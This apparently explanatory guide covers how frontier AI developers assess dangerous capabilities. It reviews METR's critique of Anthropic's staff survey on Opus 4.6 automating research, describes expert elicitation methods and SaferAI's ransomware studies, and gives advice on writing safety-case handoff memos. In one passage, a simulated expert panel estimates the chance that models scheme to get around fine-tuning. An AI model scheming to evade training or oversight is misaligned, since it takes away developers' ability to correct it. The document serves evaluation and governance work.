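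When Anthropic released the model, the company's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company had automated tests for ruling this out. A model that scored below a set level could not be good enough to do the job.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on a set of small research projects, just above the cut-off of 0.6. In another test, it sped up low-level code 427-fold with experimental software around it. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours for a 300-fold speed-up. The model still failed some tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but it had *saturated* most of them, meaning that it scored too high for them to rule out that it could do a researcher's job. High scores don't prove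 that it could, so Anthropic turned to people who had worked with the model.

### The question and the possible answers

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and *scaffolding* (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

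The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. The tally would be the same whether all 16 had 1% in mind, which would support a finding of very low risk, or 45%, which would mean Anthropic's own staff saw nearly even odds of the model becoming good enough within three months. Surveying more people would not help distinguish these cases.

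METR rated this a significant issue and recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage. It considered the small sample a minor issue. If one in ten technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would have a nearly one in five chance of including none of them.

The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level associated with the threshold, and opened by saying it was a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR had no objection to telling staff the survey's purpose, but it thought the title and opening might nudge them towards ruling the level out, and that the table's label might lead them to understate the model's abilities. METR rated this concern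 as minor too, and nobody has tested whether neutral wording would have changed the answers.

Finally, METR doubted the respondents' judgement. Its own trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can estimate such effects well, especially when they have to guess what a model they have hardly used could do with better scaffolding. METR rated this concern as significant. It's less clear whether respondents would overestimate or underestimate the model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, discussing a later poll of 130 employees, cited METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate their gains from AI. If the 16 did the same, they may have overrated Opus 4.6, and the true risk would be lower than their answers implied.

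### Five answers that changed

At first, 11 of the 16 staff said a replacement was unlikely within three months, 3 said it was likely, and 2 said it was already possible. So nearly a third gave an answer that pointed towards the threshold.

Several of these five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

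METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it doesn't mean the person's answer to the original question was no. METR suggested a more accurate summary: after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer.

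It was reasonable to go back to people whose answers seemed inconsistent, but Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied higher risk. If some of those five had misunderstood the threshold, some of the other 11 might have misunderstood it in the opposite direction. The follow-up would not have found them, so it could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. METR's own concern was that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure and rated the issue as minor, though it had received only summaries of the conversations.

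### What each retelling removed

Anthropic described the result at several levels of detail. The table starts with the fullest public account.

| Where | The result | What a reader of this version alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| System card, survey section | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible; all five of the higher answers set aside after follow-up | The answer options, the framing, the word "modest", and the person who never directly answered |
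| System card, summary of results | "0 of 16" believed that the model could become a replacement within three months | Also the five original answers and the follow-up |
| Risk Report, table of evidence | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" | Also the system card's warning that the margin to the threshold was unclear |
| Risk Report, executive summary | The model is "far from" fully automating research; the risk is "very low" | Also the survey itself |

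The warning in the third row was stronger in the system card, where Anthropic wrote that its case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that it expected, with high probability, that near-future models could cross it. In the Risk Report, this became a remark that the threshold was "not as straightforward to rule out as it was for past models".

"Far from" and "the margin is unclear" can both be true. The first is about automating all the work that research in a field requires, and the second is about replacing one entry-level researcher, a much lower bar. A director who read only the executive summary would not know that the company was unsure about the lower bar.

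The rating also changed within the report. Anthropic first wrote that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low for the time being". Two pages later it called the risk "very low", citing the same limits.

Some of the lost material would have helped Anthropic's case. Its staff had reviewed internal use of Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed to complete but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are more direct evidence than a survey answer. They appear in the system card, without a count, but not in the Risk Report's table of evidence. The table does keep the respondents' main reasons for saying no, such as the model's trouble managing a week of loosely defined work by itself.

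Readers of the Risk Report could have found the five original answers in the system card section that Anthropic referred them to, but not the answer options or the missing answer. The survey was mainly meant to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided with the chief executive whether the model had crossed the threshold. They worked from an internal Capabilities Report and another team's critique of it, and outsiders can't tell which version of the result those documents contained.

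### Two missing warrants

Even a perfect survey would have covered only part of the argument, because it was about AI research at one company, while the finding was about catastrophe from automated research in any field. To get from the survey to the finding, Anthropic relied on two assumptions that it stated or implied but did not defend.

One assumption is that AI research works as an "early proxy" for other fields, so that a model unable to automate AI research can't automate dangerous work elsewhere either. Anthropic said it concentrated on AI research because it understands this field best, but that doesn't show that AI research would be automated early. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic could have compared AI with human experts in several fields, run controlled trials of how much AI helps them, or asked specialists who had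 tried to automate their own work. Where models are still very weak, simple benchmark scores might be enough.

The system card reports that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's current cybersecurity tests, and that internal testing had shown signs of abilities the company had expected to appear later. These results don't show that cybersecurity research will be automated before AI research, but they raise a doubt that a written argument would have to address. METR did not investigate the question deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and weapons.

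The other assumption is that ruling out full automation also rules out a dangerous acceleration. METR pointed out that AI could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans still chose the direction of the research. If those tasks took up nine-tenths of a project's time and AI made them almost instantaneous, the project would finish about ten times faster.

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic described a level at which AI can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It concluded that its models had not reached that level, but most of its analysis was about full automation. The evidence on acceleration consisted of the staff's estimates of their own productivity gains (median 100%) and a study of the pace of model improvement. That study suggested relatively steady progress over about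 a year, but Anthropic had low confidence in it.

A change of policy may help to explain the gap. Anthropic wrote the survey to test for AI R&D-4, a threshold about replacing a researcher. The Risk Report was the first under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic's update log shows that the new threshold for AI research included language about AI doubling the rate of progress, so the company was partly using answers about the old threshold to meet the new one. By August acceleration was a more pressing issue, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was seeing signs of it.

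### Why METR agreed with the rating

METR rated five claims that it considered representative of the argument. It rated none of them "critical", the rating for an issue that would have made METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. A "significant" issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing that conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR agrees? |
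|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |
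| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

METR accepted the premise in the first row and the conclusion in the third, but it was uncertain about the step between them, which the missing warrants are needed to support.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the Risk Report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from elsewhere. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and by the time of the review the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared further results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered these meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough without the evidence from testing and public use. (The public system card for Claude Mythos Preview,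 a later model, includes a section of examples where that model fell short of Anthropic's researchers.)

Those months of public use are a good reason to believe the rating in May, but they could not have justified it in February, when Anthropic decided to release the model.

The case shows that a company can misstate its own survey in a published summary, and that here a reviewer with access to unpublished details found the mistake. It doesn't show that the missing reasons led to a bad decision. If the survey had gone the other way, less might have changed than one would expect. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had in place, and a written case on the risks from a model pursuing harmful aims, which Anthropic had already promised to publish for this model. The case also can't show how often reports leave out the reasons for their findings, because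 it concerns one section of one report, from a company that gave an outside reviewer access to its survey questions.

### The terms of the review and the correction

The formal review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished supplement. It contained the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for acceleration. METR also reused unpublished material from an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, including answers to more than two dozen questions. The two organizations discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

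Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could indicate where it had done so. Anthropic made no redactions. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication, although METR could say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. It published this review with its criticisms included, which is some evidence that the veto did not suppress them, but readers cannot know whether METR softened its wording to avoid a veto.

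METR wrote two versions of its review. In the original, which covers the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April, METR counted the claim that "none of the participants" believed the threshold was met as a significant issue. The updated version leaves this out because METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one participant never directly answered. METR also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements, because without it readers could think the staff had ruled out more than they were asked about.

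When METR (2026) published both versions on 8 May, it said the changes were still expected and recommended that readers use the original. After an update on 26 May, Anthropic's page of policy updates listed neither a corrected Risk Report nor a reply to METR. The company may have corrected the report without listing the change there. Its only known response about the missing answer is the explanation it gave METR in correspondence.

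## Collecting experts' reasons together with their judgements

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting judgements, often probabilities, from experts. Companies and researchers use it when no test can settle a question directly, such as how much a model would help a criminal gang. The best time to ask experts for their reasons is when they give their estimates. Someone who has to explain an estimate weeks later may have forgotten the real reason and offer a more respectable one. An organiser who has already seen the answers may also question only the people whose answers look worrying, as Anthropic did in its survey about Opus 4.6.

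### One procedure from start to finish

The established protocols differ in detail, but a full elicitation runs roughly as follows. Everyone starts with the same question and the same evidence.

1. Each expert works alone and writes down an estimate with the reasons for it. In the protocol called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), the estimate consists of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
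2. A facilitator passes the estimates and reasons round the panel, preferably without names, so that nobody gives an argument extra credit because a famous colleague made it.
3. The experts discuss where they differ and why. They may find that they read the question differently, or that one of them knows of evidence the others haven't seen.
4. Each expert makes a second estimate, again in private, and notes what has changed since the first.
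5. The organiser combines the second estimates and keeps the rest: both rounds, the written reasons and notes of the discussion.

The RAND Corporation developed Delphi, the oldest of the protocols, in the 1950s. In its usual form, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe it in *Scalable Delphi*, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the agreements, the disagreements and the reasoning behind outlying answers, and the experts revise their estimates until they settle. The experts see only the arguments that the facilitator includes in the summary. Because they don't have to meet, a panel can be very large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, is a Delphi study of 272 experts.

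IDEA is a modified Delphi in which the experts talk with each other between their first and second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, because the organiser combines their second estimates mathematically. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims for one answer instead. After private judgements and a discussion, the experts settle on the probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to all of them. The facilitator records the evidence and reasoning on standard forms during the workshop. The private judgements need to stay in the record, because a reader who receives only the agreed distribution can't tell whether the experts started close together or far apart.

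According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically lasts three to four months, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser picks questions from the experts' field whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, judging that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values mark off four ranges. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's true answers should fall once in the lowest range, nine times in each of the two middle ranges, and once in the highest.

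The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. The organiser adds up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges, where *s* is the share of answers that fell in a range and *p* is the share that should have, then multiplies the total by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds the result.

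For example, if an expert's counts are 3, 7, 8 and 2, the truth fell outside their 90% range five times instead of the expected two, and their calibration score is about 0.27. A second expert with counts of 5, 4, 5 and 6 missed 11 times and scores about 0.00001. The method multiplies the calibration score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and can drop experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The second expert would have almost no influence, even if their answers sounded precise.

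A high weight therefore means that the expert's stated uncertainty was well calibrated on questions with known answers. That is a good reason to defer to the expert, but it doesn't explain their particular answer. It also assumes that the test questions resemble the real one. An expert who knows what past ransomware victims paid may have no special insight into a model that nobody has used yet. If the only person to spot a flaw in the evidence has a weight near zero, the flaw will hardly affect the combined number, so the organiser should pass on that person's reasons too.

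The weights don't always matter much. In a 2019 study of melting ice sheets that used Cooke's method, Lorenz and Fritz found that the performance-weighted estimate for 2050 under high warming was close to one that weighted every expert equally.

### SaferAI's pilot with malware experts

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used expert elicitation to turn benchmark results into estimates of real-world risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports its pilot, in which cybersecurity experts considered a criminal group trying to create and deploy malware inside a large company. The group had a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts estimated its chance if a language model helped it, given the hardest task that the model could solve from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.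 The five tasks used had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and enter an estimate with a short rationale, five minutes for discussion, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. The researchers also excluded two who had misread the question. Only five people have estimates for all five tasks in the published table.

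The experts worked in two groups, which reached very different answers. For the hardest task, the final estimates in Group A were 70%, 70% and 75%, and both people in Group B said 38%. The average of the five is 58%, which is not close to any of their estimates. The average also depends on the size of each group, and would be 55% if the two groups counted equally.

The reasons explain the gap. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware must handle many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use such a model well. The groups agreed on what the model could do but disagreed about the warrant, the inference from solving puzzles to helping with real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't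 help, and recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. A decision maker who saw only the 58% figure might well have ordered more puzzle tests.

SaferAI published the anonymous estimates and the written reasons, which is more than most readers of an evaluation get. But the sceptics in Group B gave reasons for only 3 of their 12 first estimates, while Group A gave reasons for 16 of its 17. Most of what readers know about Group B's view comes from the researchers' summary of the conversation. The table also has only one column for reasons, so readers can't tell which argument led an expert in Group A to go from 40% to 55% on the fourth task.

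The experts also asked questions that the scenario should have answered, such as how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were working from slightly different assumptions. Two experts who both estimate 40% may therefore be answering different questions, and written reasons are often the only way to find out.

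### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts for a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. The experts considered one scenario, a ransomware attack by an experienced criminal group on a small or medium-sized company. They estimated ten quantities, such as the number of attackers, the chance of getting into the network and the size of the ransom, for each of five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore made 50 judgements, each with the four IDEA numbers and a rationale. They did this twice, with an online discussion in between.

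The answers varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 1. The spread of the open-ended answers also grew with the AI's assumed ability. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability.

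The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.8 for individual experts and averaged 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, or the expert may know something the others don't. Readers can't tell which without knowing what evidence the expert used.

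The report summarises the panel's arguments on each quantity, and a board member with no technical background could follow some of them and ask sensible questions. One argument about the number of attackers was that AI can't remove the main obstacle to joining the ransomware trade, which is getting accepted by a criminal group. One such group, LockBit, asked newcomers who wanted to use its software for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts replied that newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that is freely available. Others doubted this, because a threat is more credible from a well-known gang.

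Some of the strongest disagreement was about whether AI would help attackers get a victim to pay. One consideration was that older models tended to be good at everything or nothing, so a model that coded well also negotiated well, whereas newer training methods can produce a model that excels at technical work but writes no better than before. If that is right, a cybersecurity benchmark shows little about a model's skill at extortion, and the company needs a separate test of negotiation.

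Murray and colleagues planned to release the individual rationales separately. Lorenz and Fritz later found that these rationales averaged 234 characters, or about 40 words, which is enough for a main reason but leaves little room for a counter-argument.

To combine the answers, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random and took all the quantities from that expert's estimates. A pessimist's high number of attackers was therefore combined with the same pessimist's high success rates, and the experts' disagreement stayed visible as a wide range of results. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

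Biology may be harder than cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while estimates for biological weapons come mainly from experts' judgement. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity, and especially emphasises training experts in calibration and drawing out their disagreements in a structured way. Such panels are hard to fill. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur.

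### Language models as the panel

Because experts are scarce and slow, several teams have tried using language models instead. Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities and saw a summary of the previous round. The Delphi ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the copies' answers fell below 10 percentage points.

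The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, mainly because its probabilities were less extreme. But calibration alone is a limited test. If 35% of the events happened, a panel that answered 35% to every question would be perfectly calibrated, even though it didn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel and the human forecasters often differed most on questions about fast-moving political or organisational events. The researchers leave open whether this was because the panel lacked recent information or because such questions are complex.

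The panel's weighting is also open to question, because Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds. A copy that gave 90% three times would count for more than one that dropped from 90% to 40% after being shown a good objection. This weighting differs from Cooke's, which depends on accuracy, and it works against the purpose of exchanging arguments.

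They then used the panel to estimate how likely various defeaters in a cybersecurity safety case were to hold. The panel gave 71% to the doubt that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, and 19% to the doubt that models may scheme to get around fine-tuning. The published figures are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. The method therefore gives much the same answer each time, but copies of one model share the same training and can all make the same mistake. The results table gives no reasons, so a safety engineer who disagreed with the 71% would have no reasoning to check or dispute.

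In their newer method, Lorenz and Fritz do ask for reasons. They used panels of five simulated experts, run on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, with another copy of the model as mediator. To test the panels against known answers, they hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' results. The estimates correlated strongly with the real scores (0.91 to 0.98), but the ranges the simulated experts gave contained the real score only 39% to 80% of the time.

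They also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study. Both panels of simulated experts estimated a lower ransom with AI than the baseline without it, which made no sense. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was only about victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel had started from the average over all victims, $165,000 (30% of $550,000). The researchers found this mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were then within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. With only the numbers, the researchers could have blamed the model or concluded that the panels really disagreed with the humans.

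In the larger SaferAI study, which also tried simulated experts, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of open-ended quantities were often as much as 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much bigger rise in total risk, in places more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's companion paper, points out that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

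### Whether exchanging reasons improves the answers

To find out whether reasons help, researchers would need to show some panels only their members' numbers and other panels both the numbers and the reasons, on questions with known answers. SaferAI's studies can't show whether reasons help, because every human panel exchanged both and the right answers are unknown. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and others as evidence that the discussion in IDEA makes answers more accurate, but a discussion conveys numbers, facts and social pressure as well as reasons.

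The pilot's published estimates do show what people did after they heard each other out. The averages below are calculated from them.

| Task, from easiest to hardest | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion | Gap between groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% → 28.3% | 41.8% → 27.0% | 11.8 → 1.3 points |
| 2 | 43.0% → 41.5% | 27.4% → 27.7% | 15.6 → 13.8 points |
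| 3 | 40.0% → 39.0% | 30.0% → 30.0% | 10.0 → 9.0 points |
| 4 | 51.7% → 58.3% | 33.5% → 33.0% | 18.2 → 25.3 points |
| 5 | 70.0% → 71.7% | 37.5% → 38.0% | 32.5 → 33.7 points |

Discussion was most useful in the first task. One member of Group B had put the chance of success at 75%, although the puzzle was easy and the baseline was 25%. After the discussion, the expert lowered this to 30%. The discussion probably cleared up a misunderstanding, but the expert wrote no reason, so it may have persuaded them instead.

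The last two tasks are less encouraging because answers moved closer together within each group while the groups moved further apart. Since 38% and 72% can't both be about right, at least one group became more united around an answer that was well off. A company that had convened only that group would have seen experts in close agreement, with a shared argument. After the discussion, one person in Group B wrote that the question was "is this challenge representative of a real network environment", rather than whether the task was hard. That may have been a real improvement, or the influence of a persuasive colleague. The groups were tiny, and people weren't randomly assigned to them. An easy precaution would be to have separate groups swap written reasons before the final estimate.

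Written reasons may also leave out what influenced the estimates. In the larger study, Lorenz and Fritz found that the human experts drifted towards the panel's average in the second round but did not mention this in their rationales. They also sorted the rationales of humans and models by 11 patterns of reasoning, such as pointing to a technical limit. After they accounted for the panel and the question, these patterns explained only about 2% of the remaining differences between estimates. Such broad categories could miss the argument that mattered, but the result is a reason not to treat a rationale as a full explanation of an estimate.

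For simulated experts, another round seems to add little. SaferAI dropped the extra round after finding that it did not significantly improve the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz found that mediation cut the difference between personas on the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but the difference between models only from 4.8 to 4.4. They consider the first-round spread a better sign of uncertainty than the final one, so an organiser who keeps only the final round loses that information.

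### What to record for each judgement

A useful record must include enough for someone who wasn't there to challenge the judgement later: the evidence the expert used, the main reason for the judgement, the strongest reason against it, and what would change the expert's mind. In safety-case terms, the main reason is usually a warrant and the reason against it a defeater. Here is an invented record for a company's claim that it can take a model offline within a day.

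| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question as the expert understood it | Would staff take the model offline within 24 hours of an order to do so, including at weekends? |
| Estimates | First 80%, then 65% |
| Evidence used | One drill in March, which took six hours |
| Main reason | The drill used the same staff and the same tools as a real shutdown |
| Strongest counter-reason | Staff knew about the drill a week ahead, and no customers lost service |
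| What would change the estimate | An unannounced weekend drill: up to 85% if it succeeded, down to 40% if it failed |
| Why the second estimate differs | A colleague pointed out that the drill was announced |

The facilitator can also use the second-to-last entry to check the number. If the expert is consistent, today's 65% must be the average of 85% and 40%, weighted by how likely the expert thinks the drill is to succeed, which works out at 56%. An expert who thinks the drill has a 90% chance of success should have given about 80%, and the facilitator can point this out while the expert is still in the room.

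Experts won't fill in seven entries for every judgement in a study like SaferAI's, where nine experts made 50 each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests identifying the estimates whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the calculated risk, and the disagreements between experts that most affect the result. The judgements involved deserve all seven entries, and a sentence or two may be enough for the others.

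## Writing the handoff document

When testing ends, someone has to turn the experts' scores, transcripts, written judgements and unresolved doubts into a document for the decision maker. The writer can't include everything, so they have to choose what the decision maker needs for this decision.

### What to put in, and in what order

*Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into four components: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A writer preparing for a particular decision needs a longer list, in roughly this order:

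1. The decision the reader faces, and the options. Results that justify a small internal trial may not justify a public release.
2. The exact claim. "The model is safe" is too vague to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives a sample objective that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. Nobody would mistake a benchmark score for proof of that.
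3. The system and the conditions of the test. These include the model version, its tools and safeguards, how many attempts it had, how thorough the elicitation was, and how all this differs from what the company plans to release.
4. The results, as counts as well as percentages, with the margin of error and the rule for marking an answer right or wrong.
5. A warrant for each step from the results to the claim, since leaving one out has the same effect as treating it as certain.
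6. The assumptions, meaning whatever the argument takes for granted, such as that nobody will connect the model to new tools.
7. The defeaters and the status of each: refuted, still open, or accepted as a residual doubt. The refuted ones are worth keeping, because a reader who thinks of the same doubt can then see the answer.
8. Any disagreement among the experts, with the reasons on each side.
9. The conditions under which the conclusion lapses.

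The decision, the claim and the test conditions come before the results because a score means little without them. A reader who sees the score first may also make up their mind and skim the rest.

The lapse conditions come last because most of them follow from the assumptions. If the argument assumes that nobody will give the model new tools, it lapses when somebody does. The sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, plus some further training. Once progress or training uses up those allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

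### A score of 27 out of 50

Suppose a company tests a model on 50 long software tasks as an early warning that it might be able to do research by itself. The alert threshold is 60%. If the model solves that many, the company's policy requires a full assessment before more staff can use it. The model solves 27 tasks, and the test team writes:

> Long-task evaluation: 54%. Alert threshold: 60%. Result: pass.

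This is accurate, and most readers would move on to the next item. A reasoned version covers the nine points above in less than a page:

> The head of research must decide whether to give all research staff access to the model on Monday or wait for a full assessment, which company policy requires at a score of 60% or more. The test team claims that the model scores below 60% under the standard rules. It tested the version of 2 March with the usual tools, one attempt per task and an eight-hour limit. Staff would get the same version but could let it try again after a failure. The model solved 27 of 50 tasks (54%, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 67%). In six of the 23 failures, the test software crashed before the model had finished. The standard rules count an unfinished task as a failure, and the score is below 60% only because of that rule. If the model had solved all six, it would have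 scored 66%. The team also checked the 27 successes and found none that relied on a bug or a leaked answer. The score is useful as a warning only if the tasks resemble real research. The team believes they do, because it took them from past projects, but one of its four members disagrees because these tasks come with clear instructions and real projects often don't. The team assumes that staff will not connect the model to other tools. It doesn't know whether the model would have solved the six crashed tasks, but it can rerun them by Friday. The result will no longer hold if the model solves three or more of them, if staff give it better tools, or if anyone trains it further.

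The version with the reasoning shows two separate problems. The first is that the model may have scored below the threshold by chance. The 60% threshold lies well inside the interval, and a model that solves 60% of such tasks in the long run would still solve 27 or fewer of the 50 about 23% of the time. A more cautious policy might require the whole interval to be below the threshold, in which case a model could solve at most 23 of the 50 tasks and still pass.

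The other problem is how to count the crashes, and a larger test with the same faulty software would have the same problem.

| How the team counts the six crashes | Score | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 27 of 50 (54%) | 40–67% | Pass |
| Not at all | 27 of 44 (61%) | 47–74% | Alert |
| As successes | 33 of 50 (66%) | 52–78% | Alert |

Only the first way of counting gives a pass. Its 66% isn't the best estimate, because it assumes the model would solve all six tasks, but solving three would be enough to reach the threshold. If these six are about as hard for the model as the other 44, it would have an over 80% chance of solving at least three. But the software may be more likely to crash on the longest tasks, which the model is also more likely to fail. In that case, the chance is lower.

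The team can settle this in a few days by rerunning six tasks. The head of research would probably wait until Friday, but only after learning that there had been crashes.

### The temptation to argue for a pass

The same facts could also support a persuasive memo for a pass. Its writer could say that the team followed its standard rules, the model fell three tasks short of the threshold, and somebody checked all its successes for cheating. All of this is true, but a reader would have no reason to suspect the six crashes.

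Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists her among the critics who warn that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review well.

A safety case assumes that the system is unsafe and puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is the standard reply to concerns about the writer's motives, but it does little to address them.

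It helps more if the writer drafts the list of defeaters before the argument, while they are still easy to think of, and if the team checks welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones. In the example, a team that hoped for an alert might have searched the failures for crashes and ignored the successes, and a team that hoped for a pass might have done the reverse. Anthropic's survey follow-up, which covered only the staff with worrying answers, had the same weakness.

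Another proposal is to prepare a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, and review it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are unimpressed, because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history doesn't rule out having a colleague spend an afternoon writing a one-page risk case on why the model should fail.

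The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that in other industries, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to badly made ones. That may be right, but Greenblatt could answer that companies under pressure will produce badly made ones.

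The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners' opinions are weak evidence against Leveson's objection in particular, because people don't usually notice their own confirmation bias.

### Prose, diagrams and templates

Prose is the best format for explaining why something is true, and the reasoned memo above needs no other format. But a writer can hide a missing step behind "therefore", often without noticing, and such gaps are harder to find in longer arguments.

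Claim diagrams make the steps visible. In the notation called *Claims, Arguments, Evidence* (CAE), an argument connects each claim to whatever supports it, and this argument is the warrant. Here is part of the 27-of-50 example, written as an outline:

- Claim: the model solves fewer than 60% of the long tasks.
  - Argument: a score on 50 tasks is a fair estimate of the model's ability, provided that every recorded failure is the model's own.
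    - Evidence: the model solved 27 of 50 tasks.
    - Claim: all 23 recorded failures are the model's own.
      - Evidence: the logs confirm this for 17 failures and show a software crash in the other six.

The last claim is false as it stands, and nobody has to read a paragraph of explanation to see it.

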